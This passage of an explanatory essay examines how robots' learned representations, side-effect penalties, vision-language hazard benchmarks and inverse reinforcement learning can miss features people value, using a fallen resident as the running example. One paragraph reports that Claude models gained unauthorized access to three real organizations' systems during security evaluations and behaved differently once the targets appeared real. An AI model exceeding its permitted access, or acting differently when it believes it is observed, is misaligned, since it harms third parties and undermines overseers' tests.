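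However, AC-State, like the inverse objective that Rakelly and colleagues tested, can discard features that the reward depends on, such as the colour of a traffic light. Lamb and colleagues guarantee that the features it keeps are enough for the best policy only if the reward does not depend on the discarded ones. Their proof also assumes that the controllable part of the world changes deterministically and that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other. These assumptions exclude chance events, such as a fall, and irreversible harm.

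CF-JEPA (2026) similarly divides the world into what the robot can control and what it can't. It encodes each image as 192 numbers, 128 for the controllable part and 64 for the uncontrollable part. The model is trained so that the action the robot just took can be inferred from the controllable part but not from the other. It also learns to predict each part's next value from that part, with the action as an additional input only for the controllable part. To plan, the robot compares the controllable part of a predicted state with that of a goal image.

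The tests, all run in simulation, added coloured rectangles that slid along the edge of the image without hiding the task. With two rectangles, CF-JEPA reached the goal in 48% of trials on a task with a thin jointed arm, while the two rival models reached it in 7% and 10%. On a block-pushing task with 64 rectangles, it succeeded in 57% of trials and its stronger rival in 27%. Without rectangles, it did worse than the best rival by 25 percentage points on the arm task and 18 on the block-pushing task.

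On a task with a cube, a robot succeeded just as often when the researchers hid the whole scene or turned the camera so that the robot was out of view. Its commands specified where its gripper should go, so it needed only the encoding of the goal image. A high score on a task is therefore not always evidence of what an agent perceives while performing it.

CF-JEPA's uncontrollable part may well encode someone lying on the floor, as it encodes other background. But if the robot cannot affect the person, its planner never uses that information. A goal image showing the resident sitting comfortably would not help, because the planner compares only the controllable parts. *CF-JEPA* acknowledges that a person working beside the robot would require an extended model, since the present one assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part. A fallen person in another room satisfies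 that assumption, so the extension would not necessarily make the planner take them into account.

### Adding reward as a second test

CausalDreamer sorts features into four groups of numbers, according to whether they are relevant to reward and whether the robot can control them. Only the two controllable groups receive the robot's last action. The four groups together must still reconstruct the output of a frozen encoder.

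Extra training alone does not explain CausalDreamer's gain on familiar tasks. A version given the same extra training without the four groups scored 0.167, below the original model's 0.175, though on half as many runs. CausalDreamer did better than the original model on six of the ten familiar tasks and worse on four. On altered tasks, it did better when the background or the object changed but worse on all three new maze layouts. In four entirely new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

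Their check with altered backgrounds is more convincing. In the two tasks tested, the groups unrelated to reward absorbed 79% and 74% of the change, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding parts of the original encoding. But they did not test whether information that affects reward stays in the reward-relevant groups.

If the reward is for cups, a fallen person would probably be sorted with the background. This omission is easier to repair than it would be with bisimulation. If the frozen encoder captured the person, designers who later add safety to the reward can keep the encoder and retrain only the sorting and prediction stages. For CausalDreamer, those two stages took about 210 hours on a single graphics processor.

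The table compares what each objective favours if training succeeds. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, not test results.

| Method | Reward for cups, no telephone | Reward for cups, telephone | Reward for cups and safety, no telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Keeps the fall if it changes enough of the image | Same | Same |
| Bisimulation | Merges the fall with no fall | Same | Keeps them apart |
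| Value equivalence, with functions only about cups | Allows a model without the fall | Same | Requires the fall for predicting reward |
| AC-State | Drops the fall | Keeps it if the recordings show the effect of calls | Drops it |
| *CF-JEPA* | Leaves the fall out of the part used for control | Unclear, because help arrives long after the call | Leaves it out of the part used for control |
| CausalDreamer | Puts the fall outside the reward-relevant groups | Same | Puts it in a reward-relevant group |

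### Why many goals require a model

A robot that only delivers cups needs very little information. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour in general needs no explicit inner model, because the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its surroundings work, whatever its design or training.

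The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state completely, the chances of moving from one state to another never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. A simple goal is to bring about one of a set of states or actions immediately, at the next step or eventually. An agent can also be given a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

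The number $n$ is the length of the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle. Its failure rate $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which its probability of achieving any goal of up to $n$ sub-goals can fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent achieves it with probability at least 0.72.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" more narrowly than Zhu does, to mean an estimate $\hat{p}$ of the true probability $p$ that a given action leads from one given state to another. They show how to compute one from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

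$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The main idea is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose a sticking door opens on 70% of pushes. A robot has to push it 100 times, starting from the same state each time, and can choose either of two goals, that the door opens at most $r$ times or that it opens more than $r$ times. A competent robot chooses "more than 50" when $r$ is 50 and "at most 90" when $r$ is 90. Its choice switches when $r$ is about 70, so someone who sees only its choices can estimate how often the door opens. A less reliable robot switches less predictably, which makes the estimate rougher, while more pushes make it more precise.

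For an event with probability one half and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 when $n$ is 51 and 0.033 when $n$ is 501. Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

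None of this applies to an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of a transition probability, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If pushing a door is the best option, a robot will push it whether the door opens 51% or 99% of the time.

A competent agent can also fail to represent rare events. Suppose that from a certain state the chance of a fall at the next step is 1%. With $n$ at 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.021, which is larger than the 1% chance itself, so the agent could treat the fall as impossible. The bound rules this out only when $n$ is above 221. For a chance of 1 in 10,000, $n$ would have to exceed 22,000.

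### Goals that leave the person out

The theorem covers every feature of the surroundings because its goals include reaching any state, including those in which someone is on the floor. To recover how a fall develops, the proof would use a task that no designer would train a household robot to do well. The robot would have to wait for one step while the person is lying there, see whether they get up, return to a state in which they have fallen, and repeat this many times.

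Suppose instead that all the robot's goals concern cups, rooms and its own position, and that the fall affects none of these. A robot that ignores the fall can do as well as any other at every goal. It would make the same choices whether people in the house get up within a minute or lie on the floor all day, so its policy need not contain any information about how falls develop. Longer sequences of the same goals would not change this. The theorem does not apply to this robot because its conditions include goals that the robot never has.

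This agrees with the result for value equivalence, where adding functions about cups never excluded a model that was wrong about the fall. In both cases, adding tasks forces an agent to represent more only if the new tasks depend on something the old ones didn't. A general household robot would probably have some tasks that depend on people. To tell a resident that dinner is ready, for example, it has to know where she is and whether she responds, which gives it a reason to learn about people, though perhaps not about their breathing. Designers who want it to learn about falls may not need every possible goal, because the proof uses only $n$ either-or goals to estimate one transition probability.

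Two other assumptions of the theorem matter for the fallen person. The first is that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. If the person cannot get up and the robot cannot call for help, no sequence of actions leads back to the state in which the person was well, so the theorem does not apply to the house. It would not apply after a death either. The second assumption is that the agent sees everything, but the robot has only a partial view through a half-open door. Richens and colleagues say it is not clear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about the things it can't observe.

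Even an agent that meets all the conditions may not know what causes what within a single moment. If falls and thuds always occur together, an agent can predict the next state correctly without knowing which causes the other. This becomes a problem if the household lays a thick carpet and falls no longer make a noise. Richens and Everitt showed in an earlier paper that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of such changes.

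### Containing a model without using it

When Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a world model, they mean that a model can be worked out from its choices across many goals. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose a robot is competent at every goal, including goals about residents. If its current goal is to bring the cup to the kitchen, it can still roll past the open door, because stopping does nothing for that goal. But its designers could give it the goal of checking on residents and expect it to do well without retraining. Doing well would be evidence of the kind of flexible use at issue in the debate about decoupled representation.

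The theorem also concerns how the surroundings change, not what the agent has recorded about them. It assumes that the agent receives the full state at every step. A robot could accurately predict how long people usually stay on the floor after a fall, yet keep no record of the person it passed that afternoon, and so be unable to tell a neighbour who asked.

Conversely, a robot may encode the fall but never act on it, so a method that looks only at its choices will miss it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent knows, for example if the agent plans badly. An engineer can instead train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a feature from the agent's internal activity. A probe might show that the robot distinguishes a person on the floor from an empty floor even though it has only ever carried cups. But the engineer has to train the probe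 on labelled examples of falls, and it can be hard to tell whether the robot had already made the distinction or the probe learned to make it.

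## What happens when features people value are left out or go unnoticed?

An engineer can use a probe to check whether a robot distinguishes falls, but only if somebody has already thought of falls. People discover many omissions later, when a machine causes harm in ordinary use. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor because it treated her hair as dust.

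A self-driving car that speeds through a puddle may be choosing the best action for a short journey, but its model doesn't include pedestrians' dislike of being splashed. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give this as an example of a negative side effect, an undesired effect of an agent's action beyond the intended one. In their account, side effects arise because an agent's model and objective cover only some aspects of its surroundings, while its actions affect others too.

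An agent can fail even when its objective is sound. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move out of the road. Avoiding the birds was right, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the gulls into flying off, which their engineers later added.

Designers often can't supply such knowledge beforehand. Side effects are hard to list, people differ in what they mind, and a machine may be used somewhere unlike where its designers tested it. The problem with hair emerged only after the vacuum cleaner reached homes in Asia. Side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task are easier to find, because the failure draws attention to them. An engineer will soon examine a robot that can't get past a person lying across the corridor, but not one that delivers every cup while somebody lies in the next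 room.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish observing a side effect from recognising it as one. A robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall but have nothing that marks scratches as bad.

### Why a penalty can't protect what the agent doesn't represent

Since nobody can list every side effect, some researchers penalize change in general. They subtract from the reward a penalty for how far the agent's action has moved the world from a baseline:

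$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, d\big(\phi(s'),\,\phi(b)\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the action, and $b$ is the baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The mapping $\phi$ gives the agent's representation of a state, $d$ measures the distance between two representations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is meant to keep a robot from breaking a vase even though no one has told it about vases.

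Suppose an open door sticks out into the corridor. The robot can push it shut and go straight past, or take a detour and lose 3 points. Its representation contains only its own position, the cup and the angle of the door. In one state the room behind the door is empty, and in the other a person is lying on the floor calling for help, and nobody will hear if the door is shut. The two states have the same representation, and they still match each other after the robot shuts the door in both, or does nothing in both. The distance $d$ is therefore the same in both states, whatever formula the designers choose.

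We can set that distance to 1. If $\lambda$ is 2, shutting the door carries a smaller penalty than the detour, so the robot shuts it whether the room is empty or a person is inside. If $\lambda$ is 4, the robot takes the detour in both cases. No value of $\lambda$ makes it shut the door only when the room is empty.

The person could still affect the penalty through something the robot does represent. If her leg stops the door halfway, the robot will register that the door has opened less far than usual, so a penalty based on the door's angle would be smaller when the door hits somebody.

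More elaborate penalties have the same limitation. One measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach, and another how much its action has changed its ability to pursue other goals. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that these methods assume the state representation is good enough to calculate the deviation. They also note that researchers in this field had mostly evaluated their methods in toy worlds, where the designer decides what the state contains.

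Adding the fall to the robot's representation would solve the problem of the door but not the problem of the robot rolling past. The penalty counts changes from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The robot did not cause the fall, and the person would have stayed on the floor anyway, so rolling past incurs no penalty. The penalty would discourage calling a neighbour, because that brings a visitor into the house and gets the person off the floor. Penalties for side effects address harm that an agent causes, but they can also discourage it from helping someone who is already in trouble.

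### Feedback, questions and doorstops

Residents could tell the robot when it does something wrong. Suppose they impose a penalty of 50 whenever it shuts the door on someone who needs help, and none when the room is empty. The robot can't tell these cases apart, so it learns the average penalty. If someone is on the floor one time in ten, the average is 5, which is enough to outweigh the detour, so the robot always takes the detour. If someone is there only one time in a hundred, the average is 0.5, which is too low to outweigh the detour, so the robot always shuts the door. Feedback therefore improves the robot's behaviour on average, but the robot must also learn the missing feature to act correctly in each case.

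Saisubramanian and colleagues' own method uses feedback but puts the assigned task first. Designers set a "slack", the amount of task reward that the agent may give up to reduce side effects. With a slack of 2, the robot could not take a detour that reduced its task reward by 3, however strongly the residents objected to the closed door. The researchers therefore say the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm. Feedback also takes people's time and can be late or biased.

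Another approach is for the agent to look first for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about and, if there is none, to ask a person which features it may change. A robot using this method could ask for permission to shut the door but not for permission to leave somebody unheard, because its representation has no feature for whether people can be heard.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also propose environment shaping, in which people rearrange the surroundings so that the agent does less harm. A resident could put a doorstop under the door. The robot would then take the detour without knowing why, and the person on the floor could still make herself heard. This works even when the agent has a very limited representation, but only if people can alter the surroundings, and it may stop working if an update changes what the robot does. Similarly, the resident could have an alarm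 pendant that calls the neighbour directly, so the robot wouldn't necessarily need to perceive a fall for help to arrive.

### How bad can an omission get?

Optimizing an objective that covers nearly everything people care about can do far less good than optimizing the complete objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that acts for a person in a world with limited resources, where the attributes of the state are different sources of utility for that person. The agent's objective leaves out some of these attributes. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low.

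A small example shows why the result needs conditions. Suppose a robot has an hour to divide between delivering cups, for $x$ minutes, and looking in on a resident, for $y$ minutes. She benefits from both, with utility

$$U = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 60.$$

Thirty minutes each of $x$ and $y$ gives her a utility of 6.8. A robot whose objective counts only cups keeps moving time from $y$ to $x$, which steadily raises its score. Her utility drops to 4.1 when $y$ is one minute and to about 0 when $y$ is one second, and it falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero.

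The loss is this bad partly because cups and visits compete for the same hour. If the robot could look in on her as it rolled past without losing time, delivering more cups would not reduce her visits. The loss is also this bad because her utility has no floor. If it were $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, the cup-counting robot would lower it from 11.0 to 7.7 and no further. The size of a loss therefore depends less on how many attributes the objective omits than on whether the agent can use them up to gain something it counts, and on how much people suffer when they run out.

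Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that allowing reward functions to refer to the full state, or letting the person revise the objective over time, can improve results. But a reward that refers to the full state is of little use to a robot whose encoder has already discarded information about the resident. Revising the objective requires someone to notice the neglect, and a person lying unheard behind a door would struggle to do that.

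### Models that can recognise a hazard

Research robots that plan with a vision-language model now usually have a way to represent the fallen person. Such a model takes in images and text and produces text, which can be a plan. It has learned from large collections of pictures and writing, so it can often recognise dangers that no robot's reward has included.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) added six kinds of kitchen hazard to an existing set of simulated household tasks and tested eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families. The models accurately recognised the hazards when asked about them, but had comparatively low average success at dealing with them when they had to plan actions in the kitchen.

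A low score alone doesn't show why a model failed to deal with a hazard. The images may not show the hazard clearly enough, the model may not consider it while working on something else, or the model may give it too little weight against the task. Even a model that can identify hazards when asked about them may overlook them during a cooking task, because the task doesn't tell it to look for them.

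*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the instructions to help separate them. It has 161 simulated household tasks containing 388 safety risks. At each step the model receives images from several cameras, a list of objects it can handle and a record of its past actions, then chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening, wiping or pouring.

The benchmark checks each safety condition at the moment it matters. If a plate is dirty, the robot must wipe it before putting an apple on it. A robot that wipes the plate afterwards leaves the kitchen looking fine but has still contaminated the apple. About a quarter of the conditions are precautions like this one, which the robot must take before a risky step. The rest cover what it must do afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

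Lu, Chen and colleagues gave the models three kinds of instruction. The mildest was a general reminder to consider hazards. A stronger one told the model to list the risks first and then make a plan that dealt with them. The strongest stated the exact safety conditions and required the model to meet them. Each cell below gives the percentages of tasks finished, tasks finished safely and precautions met.

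| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Told the exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.3 / 33.8 / 16.7 | 53.8 / 33.8 / 44.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 / 94.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 76.3 / 38.8 / 23.5 | 56.3 / 33.8 / 51.7 | 83.8 / 66.3 / 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 78.8 / 42.5 / 30.3 | 75.0 / 52.5 / 62.9 | 66.3 / 58.8 / 100 |

With only the general reminder, GPT-4o finished 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. Lu, Chen and colleagues say the best models met about 25% of precautions, roughly midway between Claude's figure and Gemini's. Even the general reminder is a reminder about safety, so the results don't show how the models would behave if nobody mentioned it.

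Some of these percentages are based on small samples. The proprietary models' results are consistent with a set of 80 tasks rather than 161, so one task would change them by more than a percentage point. The benchmark also counts only the precautions that a model's actions make necessary. One smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, met 100% of the precautions counted when told the exact conditions, but it finished fewer than 2% of its tasks and so seldom reached a risky step.

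The most informative comparison is between giving the model a general reminder and instructing it to list the risks. The second instruction added no information about the scene, yet the share of precautions Gemini met rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. For about a third of the precautions, then, the images and Gemini's general knowledge were sufficient, but Gemini had not used them. This rules out a failure to see as the explanation for those cases. It doesn't show whether Gemini failed to attend to the risks or gave them too little weight, because the instruction asked it both to look for risks and to deal with them.

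Listing risks also led GPT-4o to finish far fewer tasks. A larger share of the tasks it finished were safe, but the share of all tasks that it finished safely stayed at 33.8%.

### Where the model looks

Lu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is perceiving and recognising risks. They support this with tests that changed the models' input but kept the same general reminder. Drawing boxes around the objects in view raised the share of risks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could name before planning from 47.8% to 65.7%. The boxes did not mark which objects were dangerous, so they probably helped Gemini notice objects it would otherwise have missed.

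Most models named fewer risks after writing their own caption of the scene. A general caption may mention a plate and a cabinet but leave out the stain on the plate, and a separate evaluator judging a neutral description could miss the stain for the same reason. When the researchers instead supplied an accurate description of the initial scene, the models took more precautions and finished more tasks safely.

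*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of directing attention more closely, using a separate model trained to check a robot's instructions against an image of the room. For example, heating food in the microwave is harmless in a ceramic bowl but dangerous in a metal one. Before judging whether an instruction is safe, the model must draw one box around whatever the robot will handle and another around anything nearby that could make the task unsafe.

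They made the training images by editing photographs of real rooms, often in pairs that differ only in the hazard, and tested models on 512 unsafe and 272 safe images. A model can score well on the unsafe images by flagging everything, so they also checked whether its explanation named the right hazard. GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, flagged 88% of the unsafe images but named the right hazard in only 39%, and it also flagged 55% of the safe images. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, flagged 87% of the unsafe images, named the right hazard in 61%, and flagged 25% of the safe images.

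To find out what was missing, the researchers gave various kinds of help to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from 2025, without further training.

| Help given to Qwen3-VL-4B | Right hazard named | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 29.3% |
| A list of safety principles | 47.8% | 35.6% |
| The reasoning steps to follow | 43.5% | 23.5% |
| Correct boxes | 52.0% | 22.8% |
| *HomeGuard* training | 63.7% | 22.0% |

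The correct boxes helped more than the principles did and reduced false alarms, which the principles increased. The image was the same throughout, so much of the problem was that the model did not attend to the right parts of it. But the boxes also gave the model a hint, because the software that produced them worked from images whose hazards were already known. Even with the boxes, the model failed to name the right hazard in almost half of the unsafe images, so knowing where to look was not enough. The gains from training partly reflect practice on images of the same kind. On two of the four outside benchmarks, the larger version of *HomeGuard* identified fewer risks than Gemini 3 Pro or described them less accurately.

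The models in these tests received images that already showed the scene, but a household robot has to go and look. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) places a model in a simulated home and has it search for hazards using only what it would see from its own position. The model has 20 steps to walk, turn, look up or down and report what it finds. The test has 1,000 inspection tasks, each with one to five hazards, such as paper beside a stove or a knife within a child's reach.

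A revised version of the paper includes results for models from the first half of 2026. Models are graded by F1 score, which combines the share of hazards a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro did best with 34.7 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 30.8. A person who tried 50 of the tasks scored 98.0. Newer models have come out since, but these results make it unlikely that the problem was limited to the 2024 and 2025 models in *IS-Bench*.

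Yao and colleagues blame weak recognition of risk, but their own procedure suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. When they built the test, they had GPT-5.5 check each candidate hazard from ten viewpoints, with a note describing the intended hazard, and kept only those it judged visible and genuine. GPT-5.5 had therefore accepted every hazard in the test, yet it found 31% of them when it had to look for them on its own.

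Some of the difference comes from movement. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and when the researchers stopped it from walking, its score fell by only 2.4 points. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on routes that led to hazards and on reasoning that moved from a distant clue to a closer look. It scored 45.3, well above GPT-5.5. When both models had to judge from a single fixed view, the small one scored 24.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 23.0, so nearly all of its advantage over GPT-5.5 depended on looking around. But the small model kept about two thirds of its lead over Seed-2.0-Pro under the same restriction, which suggests that it had also become better at recognising hazards.

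In *HomeSafeBench*, the model's only task is to find hazards. If a policy hardly explores even then, a robot using it is unlikely to turn towards a thud while carrying a cup, when it has another reason to keep moving.

### Warning in time

Recognising a danger is useful only if the agent does so early enough. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, a different benchmark despite its name, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 438 short videos of robots behaving dangerously at home, some from a physics simulator and others from a video generator. In each video, they marked when the robot's movement first tended towards danger, when harm became very likely and when it occurred. A model was shown two seconds of video at a time and had to output either "safe" or the time when danger began.

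GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, warned during the best period in 14% of the videos. It warned too early in 38% and missed the danger in 29%, and the remaining warnings came late. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, missed only 10% but warned too early in 67%. Every video contains a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms in safe rooms. A warning that comes before the robot has done anything dangerous may also be luck, so Claude's low rate of missed hazards is weak evidence that it understood what it was watching.

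Pu and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. They counted an error as a visual omission if a model labeled a visible, moving danger safe and did not mention the key object in its written reasoning. They counted it as a reasoning failure if the model mentioned the objects in a scene with a hidden danger but did not foresee the harm. Visual omissions made up 48% of GPT-5.1's results on the least severe hazards. But the benchmark can't show which cause is more common overall, because the definitions assign visual omissions only to the easier videos and reasoning failures only to the hardest. A model may also have detected an object that it didn't write about.

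The proposed safeguard resembles the earlier suggestion of a fast signal that directs a slower judgement. A small model monitors the video continuously and raises an alarm at once if danger is imminent. When it is uncertain, it passes a few frames to a larger model, which reasons about them. The combination scored 24.9 out of 100 for well-timed warnings, compared with 17.8 for the small model alone and 28.4 for the best single model. Its weakness is limited memory, and in one video it missed a hazard because the crucial evidence appeared only in earlier frames, which the larger model didn't receive.

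### How much of the failure is weighing?

In a failure of weighing, a model detects a hazard during its task and could deal with it, but carries on regardless. Results from *IS-Bench* suggest a limit on how often this happened. When GPT-4o had the exact safety conditions, about 11% of the tasks it finished were unsafe, compared with 58% under the general reminder. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure with the exact conditions was still 21%. Some of these cases may be failures of weighing, but a model could also have forgotten a condition or carried out the steps in the wrong order.

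These figures could understate the problem, because the instruction that described the conditions also required the models to comply with them. A fairer test would state the facts without adding a demand. *IS-Bench* comes close to this by giving the models an accurate description of where things were while keeping the general reminder the same. The models then took more precautions, which is evidence that they had been overlooking the facts rather than disregarding them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because mentioning a stain in the description also suggests that the stain is important.

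In a similar comparison, Lu, Zhou and colleagues passed *HomeGuard*'s warnings about specific risks to a Qwen planner working on *IS-Bench* tasks. Safe completion rose from 29.5% to 45.7%, and overall completion rose from 61.4% to 73.9%. Specific warnings therefore avoided the loss of task success that came from asking GPT-4o to list risks in general. The safe-completion percentages match 13 out of 44 tasks and 21 out of 46, so the samples may have been small. Even with the warnings, about 38% of the finished tasks were unsafe, because the warnings were incomplete or the planner did not act on them.

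Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

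None of the household tests includes a person who has already fallen. *IS-Bench* simulates only changes that the robot causes, and the videos in *HomeSafe-Bench* show robots creating the danger. In both, a precaution usually makes the robot's task go better, as judged by the people it serves. Stopping to help someone who has fallen in the next room would interrupt the task for an unrelated reason, so robots that notice the person could give that too little weight more often than these benchmarks suggest.

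Designers could investigate this by having the robot's model write down what it sees at each open door before it plans its next move. If the log contains "person on the floor" and the robot rolls on, it gave the person too little weight. If the log contains "corridor clear", the camera image will show whether the person was visible. Keeping this log would also change what the model attends to, as listing risks did in *IS-Bench*, so a robot that keeps one may behave better than one that doesn't. Designers would have to compare the two to learn how often a robot without the log overlooks people.

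## How can an agent learn which features people value?

Designers can search the robot's log only for things they already know matter. Some researchers try to have machines infer what else matters from what people do and say, an approach they call value learning.

### What a choice reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward. Suppose residents sometimes steer the household robot by remote control, and it learns from the routes they choose. A trajectory, written $\tau$, is a course of events from start to finish.

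The usual model adds up each feature along the trajectory and weights the totals. $\Phi(\tau)$ is the list of totals, and $\theta$ is the list of weights, which stand for how much the person cares about each feature. People don't always pick the best option, so the model makes better trajectories more probable without ruling out the others:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top \Phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta^\top \Phi(\tau')}}$$

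The robot assumes that a person choosing among the available trajectories is about 2.7 times as likely to pick one trajectory as another that scores a point lower. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a popular model of human decisions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to favour the feature weights that make the observed choices probable.

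Now suppose that one feature, $w$, has the same total $k$ on every available trajectory. With $\theta_r$ and $\Phi_r$ for all the other weights and features, the formula becomes

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta_w k}\, e^{\theta_r^\top \Phi_r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta_w k}\, e^{\theta_r^\top \Phi_r(\tau')}} = \frac{e^{\theta_r^\top \Phi_r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta_r^\top \Phi_r(\tau')}}.$$

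The factor $e^{\theta_w k}$ appears in every term, so it cancels, and the probability of the choice doesn't depend on the weight $\theta_w$. The choice is equally probable whether the person dreads the feature, enjoys it or doesn't care. More demonstrations don't help, even if $k$ changes from day to day, because the factor still cancels within each day's choice. The robot's estimate of $\theta_w$ doesn't change unless its prior assumptions tie that weight to others.

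Suppose a resident is steering the robot past someone who has fallen, and the telephone is broken. The short route to the kitchen takes one minute, and the long route takes two. She loses 1 point per minute, and the person stays on the floor either way. She takes the short route with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, regardless of how she feels about the fall.

Once the telephone works again, she has a third option. The table compares a resident who doesn't care about the fall ($\theta_w = 0$) with one who loses 5 points for leaving the person on the floor.

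| Trajectory | Minutes | Person left on floor | Score if $\theta_w = 0$ | Score if $\theta_w = -5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1 | yes | −1 | −6 |
| Long route | 2 | yes | −2 | −7 |
| Stop and call | 3 | no | −3 | −3 |

The caring resident calls with probability 94% and the indifferent one with probability 9%, so a single call favours a weight of $-5$ over $0$ by about 10 to 1. The call is much weaker evidence of how strongly she cares. A resident with a weight of $-50$ would almost certainly call too, so the call barely favours $-50$ over $-5$. The robot would have to see a choice in which getting help took, say, half an hour to tell those two apart.

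The feature cancels only if the person the robot is watching can't affect it. The robot's own abilities don't matter. Even a robot with no telephone could learn how bad falls are from a neighbour who drops her shopping and runs to help. A resident who installs a handrail months before a fall also reveals something about falls.

### What the person thought the choice was

If the resident has a working telephone and doesn't call, the same arithmetic shows that the evidence favours indifference by about 14 to 1. But she may not have noticed the person. If the robot assumes an even chance that she noticed, and that a resident who hasn't noticed behaves as if nobody had fallen, the evidence for indifference shrinks to less than 2 to 1.

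In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in mazes. They call the simplified version of a situation that someone plans with a "construal". In their main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building that she thinks is locked. An observer who ignores her mistake will conclude from her route that she likes fast food.

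The mazes contained square blocks with pale notches that a traveller could walk through. The researchers simulated four travellers, who either knew about the notches or thought the blocks were solid, and who preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one. Each traveller crossed three mazes. One learning program inferred only the traveller's rewards, assuming that she planned with the true maze. The other inferred both her rewards and her construal of the maze.

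The hard case was a traveller who preferred pink but didn't know about the notches. She could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes, so she went to yellow in the other two. The reward-only program wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that she preferred yellow. The joint program correctly inferred pink because she could show her preference in one maze, much as the resident could once the telephone was repaired. If she had never been able to reach pink, her routes would not have shown whether she wanted to.

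Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge the same routes. In the hard case 70% inferred the right preference, and in the other three cases 98% or 99% did. Across the four cases, people's judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and 0.757 with the reward-only program's. The correlations are based on only four cases, and the instructions had told participants that travellers might overlook the notches. The joint program's designers had also specified which feature someone might miss. A household robot would have to consider everything a resident might have failed to notice.

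*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) addresses the reverse problem of inferring from an actor's mistakes which features the actor can't perceive. Its model explains mistakes by a list of blind spots and a rate of random error. In one test, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't see colour. After 100 observations, the model gave 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour was the agent's only blind spot. Its estimate of random error was less accurate, at 40% when the true rate was 10%. Including that estimate was still necessary, because a version of the model without it wrongly attributed a very erratic agent's errors to extra blind spots.

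Designers could use this method on a robot that keeps rolling past people on the floor, but the observer must already know every relevant feature and the best policy. If the best action is the same whether or not someone has fallen, the robot will make no mistake that could reveal a blind spot. The model also assumes that, apart from random error, the actor does what is best given what it perceives. An observer using it would therefore mistake a robot that saw the person but gave her no weight for one that didn't see her.

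### Caring about more than one can show

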